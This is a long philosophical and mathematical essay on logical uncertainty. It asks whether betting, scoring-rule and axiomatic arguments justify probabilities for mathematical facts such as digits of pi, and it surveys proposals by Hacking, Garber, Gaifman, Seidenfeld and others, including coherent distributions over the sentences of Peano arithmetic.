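For the Brier score, the proof can be pictured geometrically. The ten stated probabilities are the coordinates of a point. Each possible answer is also a point, with a 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others, and the penalty is the squared distance from the agent's point to the true answer's point. The coherent points are the weighted averages of the ten answer points, and they fill the region between them. If the agent's point lies outside this region, moving it to the nearest point in the region brings it closer to all ten answers. If it lies in the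 region, moving it anywhere takes it further from at least one answer. De Finetti began this work with the squared-error score, and Predd and colleagues extended it to other proper scores using a more general measure of distance called a Bregman divergence.

Sure losses also arise only from incoherent numbers, so an opponent can guarantee that the agent loses if and only if some other set of numbers would outscore the agent's in every case. MacFie uses the theorem in this form. He argues that betting and scoring remain equivalent when computing power is limited, because in both the agent's decision is simple and the only hard part is the problem that the claim is about. He then uses scores to compare whole methods of assigning probabilities across many inputs.

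The scoring argument also relies on assumptions. Predd and colleagues assume that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each claim, although *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reports later results that need much weaker conditions. The definition of a proper score also assumes that the agent's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, because it weights the penalty if the claim is true by p and the penalty if it is false by 1 − p. Someone who doubts that credences have to add up could reasonably ask why they should accept a penalty chosen this way. But if they accept the Brier score, they can't dispute that a penalty of 0.904 is worse than one of 0.900.

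### Do Savage's and Cox's axioms apply to arithmetic?

Savage wanted to derive probabilities from preferences between actions, without assuming that people have prices for bets. The physicist Richard Cox started from the properties a sensible measure of plausibility should have. According to *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, the conditions of both theorems apply to bets on arithmetic "just fine". *Foundations of Probability* argues that Savage's theorem applies because a robot's reward depends on a mathematical problem and we want the robot to act consistently. A reader objected in the comments that this "oversold" the axioms, and that one has to understand their details, which do turn out to matter, before deciding that they apply.

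*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a man offers to finish making an omelet. His wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg may be rotten. The act of breaking the sixth egg into the bowl produces a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs in the state where it is rotten. Savage counts two acts as the same if they have the same consequences in every state.

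A bet that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 has the same payoff in every logically possible state, because the digit is the same in all of them. If the digit is a 7, the bet is the same act as receiving $1, so the agent must value it at exactly $1. If the digit isn't a 7, the bet is worth nothing. With these states, the theorem can only assign a probability of 1 or 0 to the digit being a 7.

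Savage lists the complete decimal expansion of pi among the things a person might be uncertain about, but calls the example "a little anomalous" because the person could work out the digits by logic alone. In a footnote he says that a person whose behaviour is logical "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". He concludes that the mathematician George Pólya's plan for a theory of the probability of conjectures could not lead to a truly formal theory. He adds that de Finetti seemed more optimistic. The later edition mentions that Hacking had argued for including mathematical uncertainty.

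The bet stops being a constant if the computation has a different output in some states. Savage's omelet example suggests how to add such states, although he doesn't apply it to pi. A cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet, so Savage uses four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know a digit of pi could have ten states, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Nine of these are impossible, but Savage's postulates are about preferences between functions, and they work the same way whether or not a state is logically possible.

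The claim that the axioms apply "just fine" is therefore right for a bet on a single digit, once somebody has listed the ten states, but it is much less convincing for arithmetic as a whole. Suppose the agent can bet on the last digit of the trillionth prime and also on whether the trillionth prime is 29,996,224,275,833. A state in which the prime ends in 7 and equals that number is obviously impossible, because the number ends in 3, so the agent can leave it out. A state in which the prime ends in 7 and is some other number is also impossible, but the agent could discover this only by finding the prime. Someone has to decide which impossible states to include, and the axioms don't help.

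Savage's first postulate also requires the agent to rank all the available acts. For any two acts, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them, and its preferences must not run in a circle. This is easy when there are ten states and only a cookie is at stake, but ranking a great many bets on arithmetic could take more work than computing the digit. Savage recommended using "modest little worlds" that suit the problem, and a bounded agent has even more reason to do so.

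Cox's theorem needs a similar adjustment. One requirement listed in *Foundations of Probability* is that plausibilities follow classical logic when the agent is completely certain. If this covers everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, a robot that is certain of the axioms must be certain of every digit of pi. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* avoids this by changing the rule for "A implies B" so that it applies only if the robot has spent less than ten seconds on deduction.

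A weaker version of Cox's requirement covers only the simple relations between "and", "or" and "not". The agent then has to treat "the digit is odd and greater than 5" the same as "the digit is greater than 5 and odd", which requires no knowledge of pi. This weaker version seems to be enough for probabilities over the outputs of one computation. Cox's argument also requires a large supply of claims with different plausibilities, which the agent can get by combining bets on mathematics with bets on dice or coins.

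### Does the agent have to name a price?

Norton thinks the betting argument assumes most of what it is supposed to prove, namely that beliefs can all be placed on a single numerical scale. The betting quotient q has to be a real number, or nobody could work out the payoffs. An agent that agrees to state its beliefs as prices has therefore put them all on that scale before any argument for the laws of probability begins.

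De Finetti thought it obvious that a person's betting shows their degree of belief. Ramsey was more careful. He acknowledged that many people think belief can't be measured, but replied that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until we say how to measure it. Norton answers that a concept is different from the way we measure it, just as time is different from the ticking of a clock. If believing something were the same as accepting bets on it, an enlightened Buddhist with no material desires couldn't believe anything.

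Norton accepts that some situations force people to put a price on their uncertainty. An insurer has to set a premium, and an airline that wants the right to buy fuel later at today's price has to decide what that right is worth. In these markets every contract has a buyer and a seller, and the prices they name are usually close together. He thinks the rules of coherent betting are correct in these markets because of how the business works, but he doesn't think they apply to belief in general.

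The wagers argument falls in between. The engineer whose simulation won't finish until Thursday has to approve or reject the bridge tonight, but nobody is asking her for a price at which she would take either side of a bet. In the cookie game, the robot can't bet against a digit at all. A deadline forces an agent to choose, but we need an additional assumption to give the agent a single price for both sides of a bet. Norton's objection therefore weakens the step from comparing bets to having odds, but not the claim that the agent has to decide.

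Norton also thinks that an agent with incoherent credences can refuse dangerous combinations of bets. An agent that would pay 12 cents for any one ticket can see that nine of them cost more than $1, and decline the ninth. He agrees with Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos that avoiding a certain loss is a matter of deductive logic and doesn't show that the agent's beliefs were improper. A defender of the argument can reply that an agent that declines the ninth ticket no longer has a quotient of 0.12 for that digit, because a quotient is a price at which it will trade. But this reply relies on the assumption that Norton rejects.

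His charge of circularity is less persuasive. Norton imagines an agent making the same bet on a long series of similar claims, of which a fraction r turn out to be true. The agent's average gain is (r − q)S from betting on the claims and (q − r)S from betting against them, so the two are equal only if q = r. Since the fractions for a full set of alternatives add up to 1, the quotients must as well, and Norton concludes that the idea of a fair price already contains the laws of probability. This follows if a fair price is one at which the agent would in fact do equally well on either side. But the betting argument requires only a price at which the agent is willing to take either side, and an agent can mistakenly be willing to do so at 0.12 for every digit.

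### Separate prices for buying and selling

One response is to give the agent two prices for each bet. Norton traces this idea to the statistician Cedric Smith in 1961 and to Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. The lower quotient is the highest price at which the agent will buy a bet, and the upper quotient is the lowest price at which it will sell one. At prices in between, it does neither. For example, a robot might buy a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 3 for up to 10 cents, sell one for 40 cents or more, and refuse to trade at 25 cents. Walley thought people should leave such a gap when they have little information, and called the demand for a single number "the Bayesian dogma of precision".

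Norton says that no Dutch book can be made against an agent whose lower quotient is below its upper one, which is true for bets on a single claim but not always for bets on several. An agent that buys tickets on all ten digits for 12 cents each will lose 20 cents, even if it never sells one for less than 30 cents. The agent can avoid sure losses only if its ten buying prices add up to at most $1 and its ten selling prices add up to at least $1.

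The prices therefore don't have to be strictly additive. The agent should be willing to pay at least as much for a ticket on "1 or 3" as for separate tickets on 1 and 3 together, because the payouts are the same, but it may be willing to pay more. The robot knows that the trillionth prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so it can pay a dollar for a ticket that covers all four digits and still pay only 10 cents for a ticket on any one of them.

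In exchange, the agent gives up having a single credence and some of the guidance it provides. Suppose a correct answer is worth $8 and the robot's credence in its best guess lies anywhere between 0.10 and 0.40. Computing is worth at most s(1 − p), so the upper limit on its value lies between $4.80 and $7.20. If computing costs $6, the robot can no longer use this rule to decide whether to compute or guess. The agent also gives up Savage's first postulate, because it doesn't rank some pairs of acts. Savage admitted that he was somewhat tempted to explore this possibility.

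At the extreme, an agent could have a lower quotient of 0 and an upper quotient of 1 for every output it hasn't computed. Walley associates this state with complete ignorance. The agent would be safe from opponents because it would accept only bets it couldn't lose, but its quotients would be useless for making decisions.

Less extreme agents can have the same trouble when they must choose. Suppose the engineer should approve the bridge only if the probability that it will hold is above 0.99, and her lower and upper quotients are 0.97 and 0.995. She could refuse to trade at 0.99, but she can't avoid deciding about the bridge, since leaving it unapproved is also a decision. Coherence alone doesn't determine which option she should choose, so she needs a further rule, such as choosing the option with the best expected result under the most pessimistic probability in her range.

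## Does betting on a fixed result expose the agent to a sure loss?

If all ten possible digits count as possible cases, no opponent can guarantee a profit against an agent that buys and sells tickets on them at 10 cents each. But in the standard theory, the sixth decimal of pi is 2 in every possible case, so an opponent who buys the agent's ticket on 2 always pays 10 cents and collects $1, which fits the definition of a sure loss for the agent. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether this shows anything wrong with the agent, and several have changed the theory to avoid or accommodate the result.

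### De Finetti's theorem and the sixth decimal of pi

Seidenfeld and colleagues present de Finetti's theorem as a game. A moderator lists some quantities whose values depend on how things turn out, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the number of heads in five tosses. The agent names a price for each, which de Finetti called a prevision. An opponent then picks finitely many of the quantities and sets a stake for each. If X(w) is the value of a quantity in case w, p(X) is its price and a is the stake, the agent gains

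$$a\,[X(w) - p(X)].$$

As with betting quotients, a negative stake means the agent is selling. The prices are incoherent if some choice of stakes guarantees the agent a loss.

De Finetti proved that the prices are coherent if and only if a single probability distribution makes each price the expected value of its quantity:

$$p(X) = \sum_w P(w)\,X(w).$$

With infinitely many cases, an integral replaces the sum, and the probabilities need to be additive only for finitely many claims at a time. A ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true has an expected value equal to the claim's probability, so the theorem covers betting quotients. It also covers bets that the two sides call off unless some condition holds. If the agent prices a ticket on 3 and a ticket on 7 at 25 cents each, its price for a ticket on 3 that is void unless the digit is 3 or 7 has to be the conditional probability, 0.25/0.5, or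 50 cents. The theorem applies to prices that an agent names at one time and doesn't address how the agent should change them after learning something.

If X has the same value c in every case, its only coherent price is c, because any weighted average of c with itself is c. The ticket on "the sixth decimal of pi is 2" pays $1 in every case, so its only coherent price is $1. If the agent sets a price P below $1, an opponent can buy the ticket, and the agent loses 1 − P whatever happens. A price above zero for a ticket on any other digit also exposes the agent to a sure loss, because an opponent can sell the agent that ticket, which never pays.

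The definition requires only that suitable stakes exist, not that anyone can find them. An opponent can profit from prices of 12 cents on each digit without knowing the correct digit. But the opponent needs to know it to profit from prices of 10 cents, because mistakenly buying the ticket on 7 would lose 10 cents.

### An opponent who has done the calculation

A defender of the wagers argument can reply that this opponent knows more than the agent does. Somebody who has seen a coin land heads can profitably buy tickets on heads for 50 cents from a person who hasn't, and nobody concludes that the seller was irrational. An opponent who has computed the sixth decimal of pi is in the same position as that buyer. The forum post *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* takes this general attitude, and its author reports finding logical uncertainty no more confusing than empirical uncertainty.

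The coin could have landed tails, so the buyer's profit on that bet isn't sure in de Finetti's sense, whereas the digit couldn't have been different. But this difference doesn't help an agent that can't yet tell which digit is possible.

A better reason to doubt the parallel is that the person who peeked at the coin has made an observation, while the person who computed the digit has only had more time than the agent. Suppose an agent has measured the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and knows Pythagoras' theorem, and an opponent offers bets on the length of the third side. If the sides are 3 and 4 metres, and the agent gives "the third side is 5 metres" a credence of one half, most people would say that the agent had failed to think. If each length is a number with a million digits and the agent has five seconds, they would more likely say that the opponent had inside information.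 The two calculations differ only in length, and it is hard to say at what length the verdict should change.

If lack of time excuses every loss that a calculation would have prevented, it also excuses the loss from paying $1.20 for ten 12-cent tickets, because adding up the prices is a calculation too. The betting argument then no longer gives the agent a reason to make its prices add up to 1. The defender needs a way to separate the losses an agent should have foreseen from those it couldn't have.

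The other half of the reply is that an agent that keeps losing can stop. Suppose the agent prices "odd" at 50 cents for a series of distant digits of pi, and starts with a credence of 1% that the opponent has already computed them. An opponent who was guessing would win ten bets in a row about once in 1,024 attempts. If the opponent does win ten in a row, the agent's credence that the opponent knows the digits should rise to

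$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99/1024} \approx 0.91.$$

By then the agent has good reason to stop betting, or to treat the opponent's next choice of side as evidence about the digit. A bettor at a racecourse would reason the same way about a stranger who always picked the winner, so the parallel seems to hold completely here.

Stopping offers only limited protection, though, because the agent has to lose several times before it learns anything, and a single large bet gives it no record to learn from. The engineer with the bridge can't stop at all, but she has less to fear than a bookmaker from a better-informed opponent, because nobody is choosing her side of the bet.

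The reply is a convincing defence of the agent's conduct, but it doesn't change the theorem. The sixth decimal of pi is 2 in every case on de Finetti's list, so the agent's guess can count as coherent only with a different list of cases.

### Changing what counts as possible

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Hacking proposed letting the list of possible cases depend on what the agent has worked out. He pointed out that a person may know one claim, and know that it implies a second, without knowing the second, because they haven't put the two together. Before the calculation, all ten digits count as possible cases, and a price of 10 cents on each is coherent. After it, only 2 remains possible, and the price of the ticket on 2 has to rise to $1.

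Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what then remains of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent prices. Their worry is fair. An agent that hasn't noticed that only one digit can be right still counts "all ten tickets win" as possible, so even its prices of 12 cents are coherent in Hacking's sense. But an agent that has noticed that exactly one ticket will pay, and still buys all ten for $1.20, is incoherent even in Hacking's sense. The distinction therefore survives, but one has to know which cases the agent has ruled out to tell whether its prices are coherent. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, calls Hacking and Pettigrew's response to the problem of logical omniscience compelling.

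De Finetti suggested a different relaxation in 1974. In the standard theory, an agent with credences in two claims must also have a credence in their conjunction. De Finetti required only that an agent with prices for two tickets also have a price for any bundle of them. An agent that prices "the digit is odd" at 50 cents and "the digit is above 5" at 40 cents must price the pair of tickets at 90 cents, but it doesn't need a price for "the digit is odd and above 5". If it does name one, that price must be between 0 and 40 cents to be coherent. This spares the agent many calculations, but it doesn't help with the digit of pi or with Peirce's law.

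Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), started from the idea that Bayesians are trying, in part, to systematize people's intuitive reasoning. His agent knows the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but treats the statements that these words connect as unanalysed units. If T stands for "the sixth decimal of pi is 2", T doesn't follow from that logic, so a credence of 0.1 in T is coherent.

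The same device gives an account of Einstein and Mercury. Let H be general relativity, and let L be the claim that H implies the observed shift in Mercury's orbit. A physicist who treats L as a unit can be unsure of it. Suppose her credence in H is 0.3, and she thinks L has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false. When she finishes the calculation and learns L, Bayes' rule gives

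$$P(H \mid L) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} \approx 0.46.$$

She becomes more confident in the theory without making a new observation, as Einstein did. Her confidence rises only if she thinks L is more likely if H is true, and the logic of "and", "or" and "not" doesn't require her to think so. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that Garber's solution and its successors, including one by Hartmann and Fitelson, have serious internal difficulties and that no approach of this kind can solve the problem of old evidence. He also thinks, following Rosenkrantz, that Bayesians never needed to leave the classical theory to deal with the problem.

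Garber's agent can also, oddly, doubt simple arithmetic while knowing very complicated logical truths. It must be certain of every logical truth built from "and", "or" and "not", which are enough to express "if". So it knows Peirce's law at once, while Pettigrew's student has to fill in a truth table. It must also know the result for a formula with 40 letters, whose table has about a trillion rows. Yet it may doubt "2 + 2 = 4" if a single letter stands for that whole statement. Seidenfeld and colleagues make the general complaint that an agent's actual reasoning need not have the same limits as the weakened logic.

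Haim Gaifman's proposal of 2004 limits the amount of logic the agent must know instead of the kind. The agent considers only a finite set of sentences, and a proof counts only if every step of it belongs to the set. Two equivalent sentences can then have different credences if the proof of their equivalence needs a sentence from outside. Over such a set, the laws of probability amount to four requirements:

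1. No sentence has a negative credence.
2. If the set contains a proof of a sentence, its credence is 1.
3. If the set contains a proof that two sentences aren't both true, the credence that at least one is true is the sum of their credences.
4. If the set contains a proof that two sentences are equivalent, they have the same credence.

Gaifman's example is the belief of Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century French friar and mathematician, that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is prime. The number has 21 digits. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it isn't prime, and Frank Nelson Cole found its factors in 1903:

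$$2^{67} - 1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

Anyone can check this by long multiplication in about an hour, but a set limited to the sentences Mersenne had considered would not include that multiplication. If the set contains no other disproof, the four requirements allow him a high credence that the number is prime. If he adds each line of the multiplication and the definition of a prime, the set contains a proof that the number isn't prime, and his credence must fall to 0.

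Gaifman's scheme fits the way people learn mathematics better than Garber's does, because one more page of working can change what the agent has to believe. It also fits the logic student's case, if her set grows by one row of the truth table at a time. But Seidenfeld and colleagues' complaint applies here too. A finite set can be very large, and an agent may have every line of a proof in its set without seeing that the lines form a proof, yet Gaifman's scheme requires the agent to recognize everything that follows within its set.

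Seidenfeld and colleagues also object that none of these proposals includes a decision theory, so an agent with the modified credences wouldn't know how to act on them. This doesn't look like a serious problem for simple bets, because an agent could attach payoffs directly to Hacking's cases, as Halpern and Pass do with their impossible states. The objection is stronger where no rules fix the payoffs.

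### Good's Stooge

I. J. Good, who named type II rationality, also invented the Statistician's Stooge, an imaginary assistant who sees all the data and passes on only what the Statistician has told him to. This keeps the Statistician from learning too much, but it breaks the principle of total evidence, by which people should use everything they know. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the pair to show how someone could learn about pi while keeping her credences coherent.

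Their Statistician considers a point chosen at random inside a circle of radius r, and asks how likely it is to fall inside a square whose corners lie on the circle. The circle has an area of πr². The diagonal of the square is 2r, so by Pythagoras' theorem its area is 2r². The probability is therefore

$$\frac{2r^2}{\pi r^2} = \frac{2}{\pi}.$$

She knows pi only as far as 3.14159. Long division gives her the first four decimals of the probability, 0.6366, with certainty, but the next digit could be 1 or 2. If she is offered a ticket on the square for 63.662 cents, she can't say whether the price is favourable. It is slightly too high, and on a stake of $1 million she would lose about 23 cents on average. The position of the point is an ordinary random event, and she knows exactly how to calculate its probability. But she still doesn't know what her own credence is, because her logical ignorance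 affects even an ordinary empirical bet.

The Stooge helps by hiding where the number comes from. He takes a circle of radius √2 centred on the origin, whose inscribed square has corners at (±1, ±1). He draws random points in it and checks whether both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. He tells the Statistician only that he is testing whether each point falls in some region of the circle, and reports "yes" or "no". For her, the region's share of the circle, θ, is an unknown quantity like the bias of a coin. It has different values in different possible cases, so she can spread her credence over them without risking a sure loss. She first treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

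In the example, the Stooge draws 10<sup>16</sup> points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them fall in the region. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the Statistician's credence that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is then above 0.999. The Stooge knows that θ equals 2/π, so he can convert her range into one for π, from about 3.14159202 to 3.14159296. Every number in that range has 2 as its sixth decimal, so he can report that she has a probability of at least 0.999 that the digit is 2.

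Sampling would be an impractical way to find the digit. At a billion points a second it would take nearly four months, and each further decimal place would need about a hundred times as many points. But the calculation shows that someone can use standard statistics to learn about a mathematical constant.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object to the disguise. The Statistician has to say precisely what she knows and doesn't know about pi before anyone can build a substitute quantity that hides the right facts, and it isn't clear how she could do that. The hidden fact also matters to the data, because the Stooge has to know that the region is that particular square to classify the points. It is also difficult to call the final figure her credence about pi, because her credence is about θ. If the Stooge tells her that θ is 2/π, then θ is again a fixed number to her, and by de Finetti's theorem any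 uncertainty about it is incoherent.

### How incoherent is a guess?

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to admit that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and to measure how incoherent it is. De Finetti's test gives only a yes or a no. If an agent rounds a coherent set of probabilities to ten decimal places, or to two, the results may not add up to exactly 1. Both rounded sets can therefore fail the test, but it would be strange to call them equally defective.

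They divide the opponent's guaranteed gain, G, by the amount at risk, which they call the escrow, e:

$$H = \frac{G}{e}.$$

Without the division, an opponent could make the measure as large as they liked by raising the stakes. One choice of escrow is the sum of the most the agent could lose on each bet. H is then the agent's guaranteed rate of loss. If the agent's prices for a full set of alternatives add up to q, and q is more than 1, the opponent does best by selling the agent equal amounts of every ticket, and the rate is (q − 1)/q. For ten tickets at 12 cents each, that is 0.2/1.2, or one-sixth. If the tickets are 8 cents each, the opponent buys all ten. The agent again loses 20 cents, but as the seller it risks 92 cents on each ticket, so its rate of loss is only 0.2/9.2, about 2%.

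Which set of bets has the highest rate of gain or loss depends on the choice of escrow. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider an agent that will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for tickets on three alternatives. An opponent who sells it all three is certain to make 50 cents and risks $1.50, counting each ticket separately, so the rate of gain is one-third. An opponent who sells it only the first two is certain to make just 30 cents but risks only 70 cents, so the rate rises to three-sevenths. The agent's rate of loss, however, is highest when it buys all three.

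Neither rate is much use for the digit of pi. An agent that sells the ticket on 2 for price P loses 1 − P in every case, so the most it can lose is also 1 − P, and its rate of loss is 1 however good the guess was. For single prices of this kind, Seidenfeld and colleagues use a neutral escrow equal to the size of the stake. For a constant c with a price of P, the degree of incoherence is then

$$|c - P|.$$

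The ticket on 2 has a true value of $1, and the two measures treat its possible prices very differently:

| Price of the ticket on 2 | Sure loss | Rate of loss | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| $0.90 | $0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| $0.99 | $0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| $1.00 | none | 0 | 0 |

An incoherent agent can also avoid making things worse when it sets a new price. Suppose someone asks the agent that prices each digit at 12 cents to price "the digit is odd" as well. By Seidenfeld and colleagues' theorem, the agent can choose any price from 40 to 60 cents without raising its rate of loss above one-sixth. If it chooses 40 cents, an opponent's best trade is to buy that ticket and sell the agent the five odd digits for 60 cents. The agent then loses 20 cents with $1.20 at risk, which is still one-sixth. If it chooses 35 cents, the same trade costs it 25 cents with $1.25 at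 risk, and the rate rises to one-fifth.

For bets that may be called off, the price that Bayes' rule gives is always within the permitted range. To price a ticket on 3 that is void unless the digit is 3 or 7, the agent can divide 12 cents by 24, as a coherent agent would. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that an agent doesn't have to be coherent to favor Bayes' rule.

This gives them a way to learn about pi without a Stooge. The agent knows that the square's share of the circle is 2/π, but it still starts with the same spread of credence over values from 0 to 1. Its initial price is therefore 0.5 for a constant whose value is about 0.637, which makes it incoherent by about 0.137 on the neutral measure. It then draws random points and applies Bayes' rule as if the share were unknown. Its typical error is about 0.005 after 10,000 points and about 0.0005 after a million. Seidenfeld and colleagues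 prove that the error goes to zero with probability 1 as the sample grows. The proof requires that the agent didn't exclude the true value at the start, that its probabilities for the data given each possible value are themselves coherent, and that different values give different probabilities for the data.

This repair requires the least pretence from the agent, but it gives little help when the agent has to bet. To calculate |c − P|, the agent would need to know c, and if it knew c it could use that as its price. An agent with a price of 10 cents on each digit can work out that its neutral rate is 0.9 for one of the ten tickets and 0.1 for the others, but not which ticket has the 0.9 rate. The theorem's guarantee applies to a procedure that the agent keeps following. An agent with ten seconds and no samples can't use it to decide whether to start from 0.1 or 0.3.

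### Is ignorance of arithmetic a defect?

The disagreement behind these repairs is about whether the agent has a failing and, if so, what kind. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that a rational agent is committed to everything that follows from its beliefs. People often fail to meet this commitment, and Levi regarded that as a defect to treat, for example with training, therapy or better equipment. Gaifman thought that failing to deduce something is usually ordinary ignorance. On this view, Mersenne's ignorance that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 isn't prime was much like his ignorance of what lay at the bottom of the Pacific, and he had no defect that needed treatment.

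Levi can explain why an agent should trust a calculation over a guess. When the agent computes the digit and the answer conflicts with its earlier opinion, it must give up that opinion, and it already had all the premises that count against it. But Levi's remedies for not knowing a distant digit amount to computing it, which, as Savage pointed out, can cost more than the digit is worth. A person who declines to spend $7 to find out something worth $6 to them doesn't seem to need a remedy. Gaifman describes that person better, but Levi's description seems right for somebody who can see that ten tickets cost $1.20 and buys them anyway.

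The argument has continued as a debate about whether epistemology should set norms for ideal agents or for limited ones. According to Lopez-Wild, Jennifer Carr defended ideal norms in 2022, arguing that norms for limited agents depend on arbitrary choices. People who set such norms usually excuse slow thinking and a small memory but not unreliable rules of thumb or implicit biases, although all of these are human limitations. Carr thinks only convention separates the limitations they excuse from the ones they don't. The triangle raises the same question, since somebody has to decide how long a calculation must be before an agent is excused for failing to do it.

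David Thorstad replied in 2024 that the line can follow the agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the facts about its abilities that don't change over time. For example, the capacity of a person's working memory is part of the architecture, but its current contents aren't. This gives the defender of the wagers argument part of the answer they need to the better-informed opponent. An agent built to add ten numbers has no excuse for paying $1.20, but we can excuse an agent for not knowing the last digit of the trillionth prime if its processor can't count a trillion primes in ten seconds. Stored results are harder to classify. A robot can download Booker's table of primes this afternoon, so having the table isn't a fixed fact about its architecture, but it greatly affects what the robot can work out in time.

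Thorstad accepts that what is rational for an agent will then depend on its abilities and on the time and effort needed to use them. Lopez-Wild suspects that defenders of ideal norms won't like this, but finds the ideal theory unsatisfactory too. No human meets its standard, so the careful planner and the person who consults tea leaves both count as irrational. Someone who accepts the ideal norm can partly answer that complaint by using rates of incoherence to say how far each falls short.

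Lopez-Wild proposes a middle position, computable Bayesianism, in which a Turing machine must be able to calculate an agent's credences. If no machine could satisfy a norm even with unlimited time and memory, no real agent can, and Lopez-Wild concludes that it isn't a norm for real agents. The main example is a lottery that de Finetti wanted to allow, in which every whole number has the same chance of winning. Each number must have a probability of 0, since any larger probability would add up to more than 1 across infinitely many numbers, yet the probability that some number wins is 1. Such probabilities are additive for any finite collection of claims but not for an infinite list.

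Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute probabilities of this kind if sets are described to it in a certain way. Suppose the program receives the members of a set one at a time and has to estimate the probability that the set contains the winner. The answer is 1 if the set turns out to include every number and 0 if it stops somewhere. The program has to output an estimate after receiving only finitely many members, when both answers are still possible. The result depends on how the program receives the information, and Lopez-Wild acknowledges that the proof makes a choice here. A program given the finite description "every number above 100" could output 1 immediately.

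Under computable Bayesianism, an agent has no excuse for a credence of 0.1 in "the sixth decimal of pi is 2", or for not knowing the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal. The view relies on the principle that nobody ought to do the impossible, and a Turing machine with unlimited time can compute any digit of pi. The principle does excuse an agent from having credence 1 that a computation halts whenever it does and 0 whenever it doesn't, because that would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve. The excuse for the robot with ten seconds would have to depend on its time limit, and Lopez-Wild deliberately leaves time out.

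It is also unclear how much of the betting argument would hold in this setting. Lopez-Wild notes that nobody has yet proved computable versions of the Dutch book theorems, and that other parts of Bayesian theory are already known to fail when computability is required. For example, Ackerman, Freer and Roy showed in 2019 that the conditional probabilities an agent needs for learning are sometimes uncomputable even when its credences are computable.

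## How do probabilities for computations differ from probabilities for sentences?

So far the agent has bet on one computation at a time, and the possible cases have been that computation's possible outputs. The alternative is to give probabilities to all the sentences of a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic. That covers many more questions, but under the usual rules the agent must be certain of the output of every computation that halts.

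### A weighted mixture of complete theories

A theory is consistent if its axioms don't lead to a contradiction. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, the axioms prove either the sentence or its negation. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't be both. If it is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then there are sentences that its axioms neither prove nor disprove. Logicians call these sentences independent.

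For example, suppose a program goes through every possible proof in Peano arithmetic, in a fixed order, and checks whether it ends in "0 = 1". If the program finds such a proof, it prints the proof's number in the list and halts. The sentence "this contradiction search never halts" is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove this sentence if it is consistent. If its axioms are true, it can't disprove the sentence either.

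Someone who wants a complete theory has to add axioms. They can add either the independent sentence or its negation without creating a contradiction, then do the same for each sentence that is still open. This produces a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which proves or disproves every sentence in the language. There are infinitely many such extensions, which all contain the theorems of Peano arithmetic and differ only on independent sentences.

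In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues call a probability distribution over sentences coherent if it meets two conditions:

1. If φ is a theorem, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If it is a theorem that φ and ψ aren't both true, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

They credit Haim Gaifman with a proof, published in 1964, that every such distribution amounts to a way of spreading a total weight of 1 over the complete, consistent extensions. The probability of a sentence is the total weight μ of the extensions T* that contain it:

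$$P(\varphi) = \mu\big(\{T^* : \varphi \in T^*\}\big).$$

Weights of this kind produce a coherent distribution. A theorem is in every extension, so its probability is 1. If two sentences can't both be true, no extension contains both, so the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

To turn probabilities into weights, we list all the sentences. We divide the total weight between the first sentence and its negation according to their probabilities, then divide each share between the second sentence and its negation, and so on down the list. These divisions form an infinite tree, and each path through it is a complete set of answers. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so the answers on a contradictory path already conflict at some finite stage. P gives that combination of answers a probability of 0, so the path gets no weight.

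This is very close to de Finetti's theorem about prices, with complete theories as the possible cases. An agent whose prices come from a coherent distribution cannot face a sure loss if every complete, consistent extension counts as possible.

### Random theories and black ravens

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a way to choose the weights. A process draws sentences one at a time from a simple random grammar, which builds them piece by piece, and keeps each sentence only if it is consistent with all the sentences kept so far. The process continues forever, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it is eventually kept.

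Short sentences are drawn more often than long ones, so they have more influence. In Jeremy Hahn's restatement of the procedure, a sentence's chance of being drawn is proportional to 2<sup>−length</sup>. If a sentence and its negation were the only candidates, and the negation were one symbol longer, the sentence would get a probability of two-thirds. In practice, many other sentences imply one or the other, so the calculation is much more complicated.

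Demski shows that the result obeys the laws of probability. The procedure never keeps a contradiction, so contradictions have probability 0. A provable sentence can't conflict with a consistent collection, so the procedure never rejects it. Over infinitely many draws it is certain to be drawn, so it has probability 1. If A implies B, the procedure can't add anything that rules out B to a collection containing A, so it eventually adds B too. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

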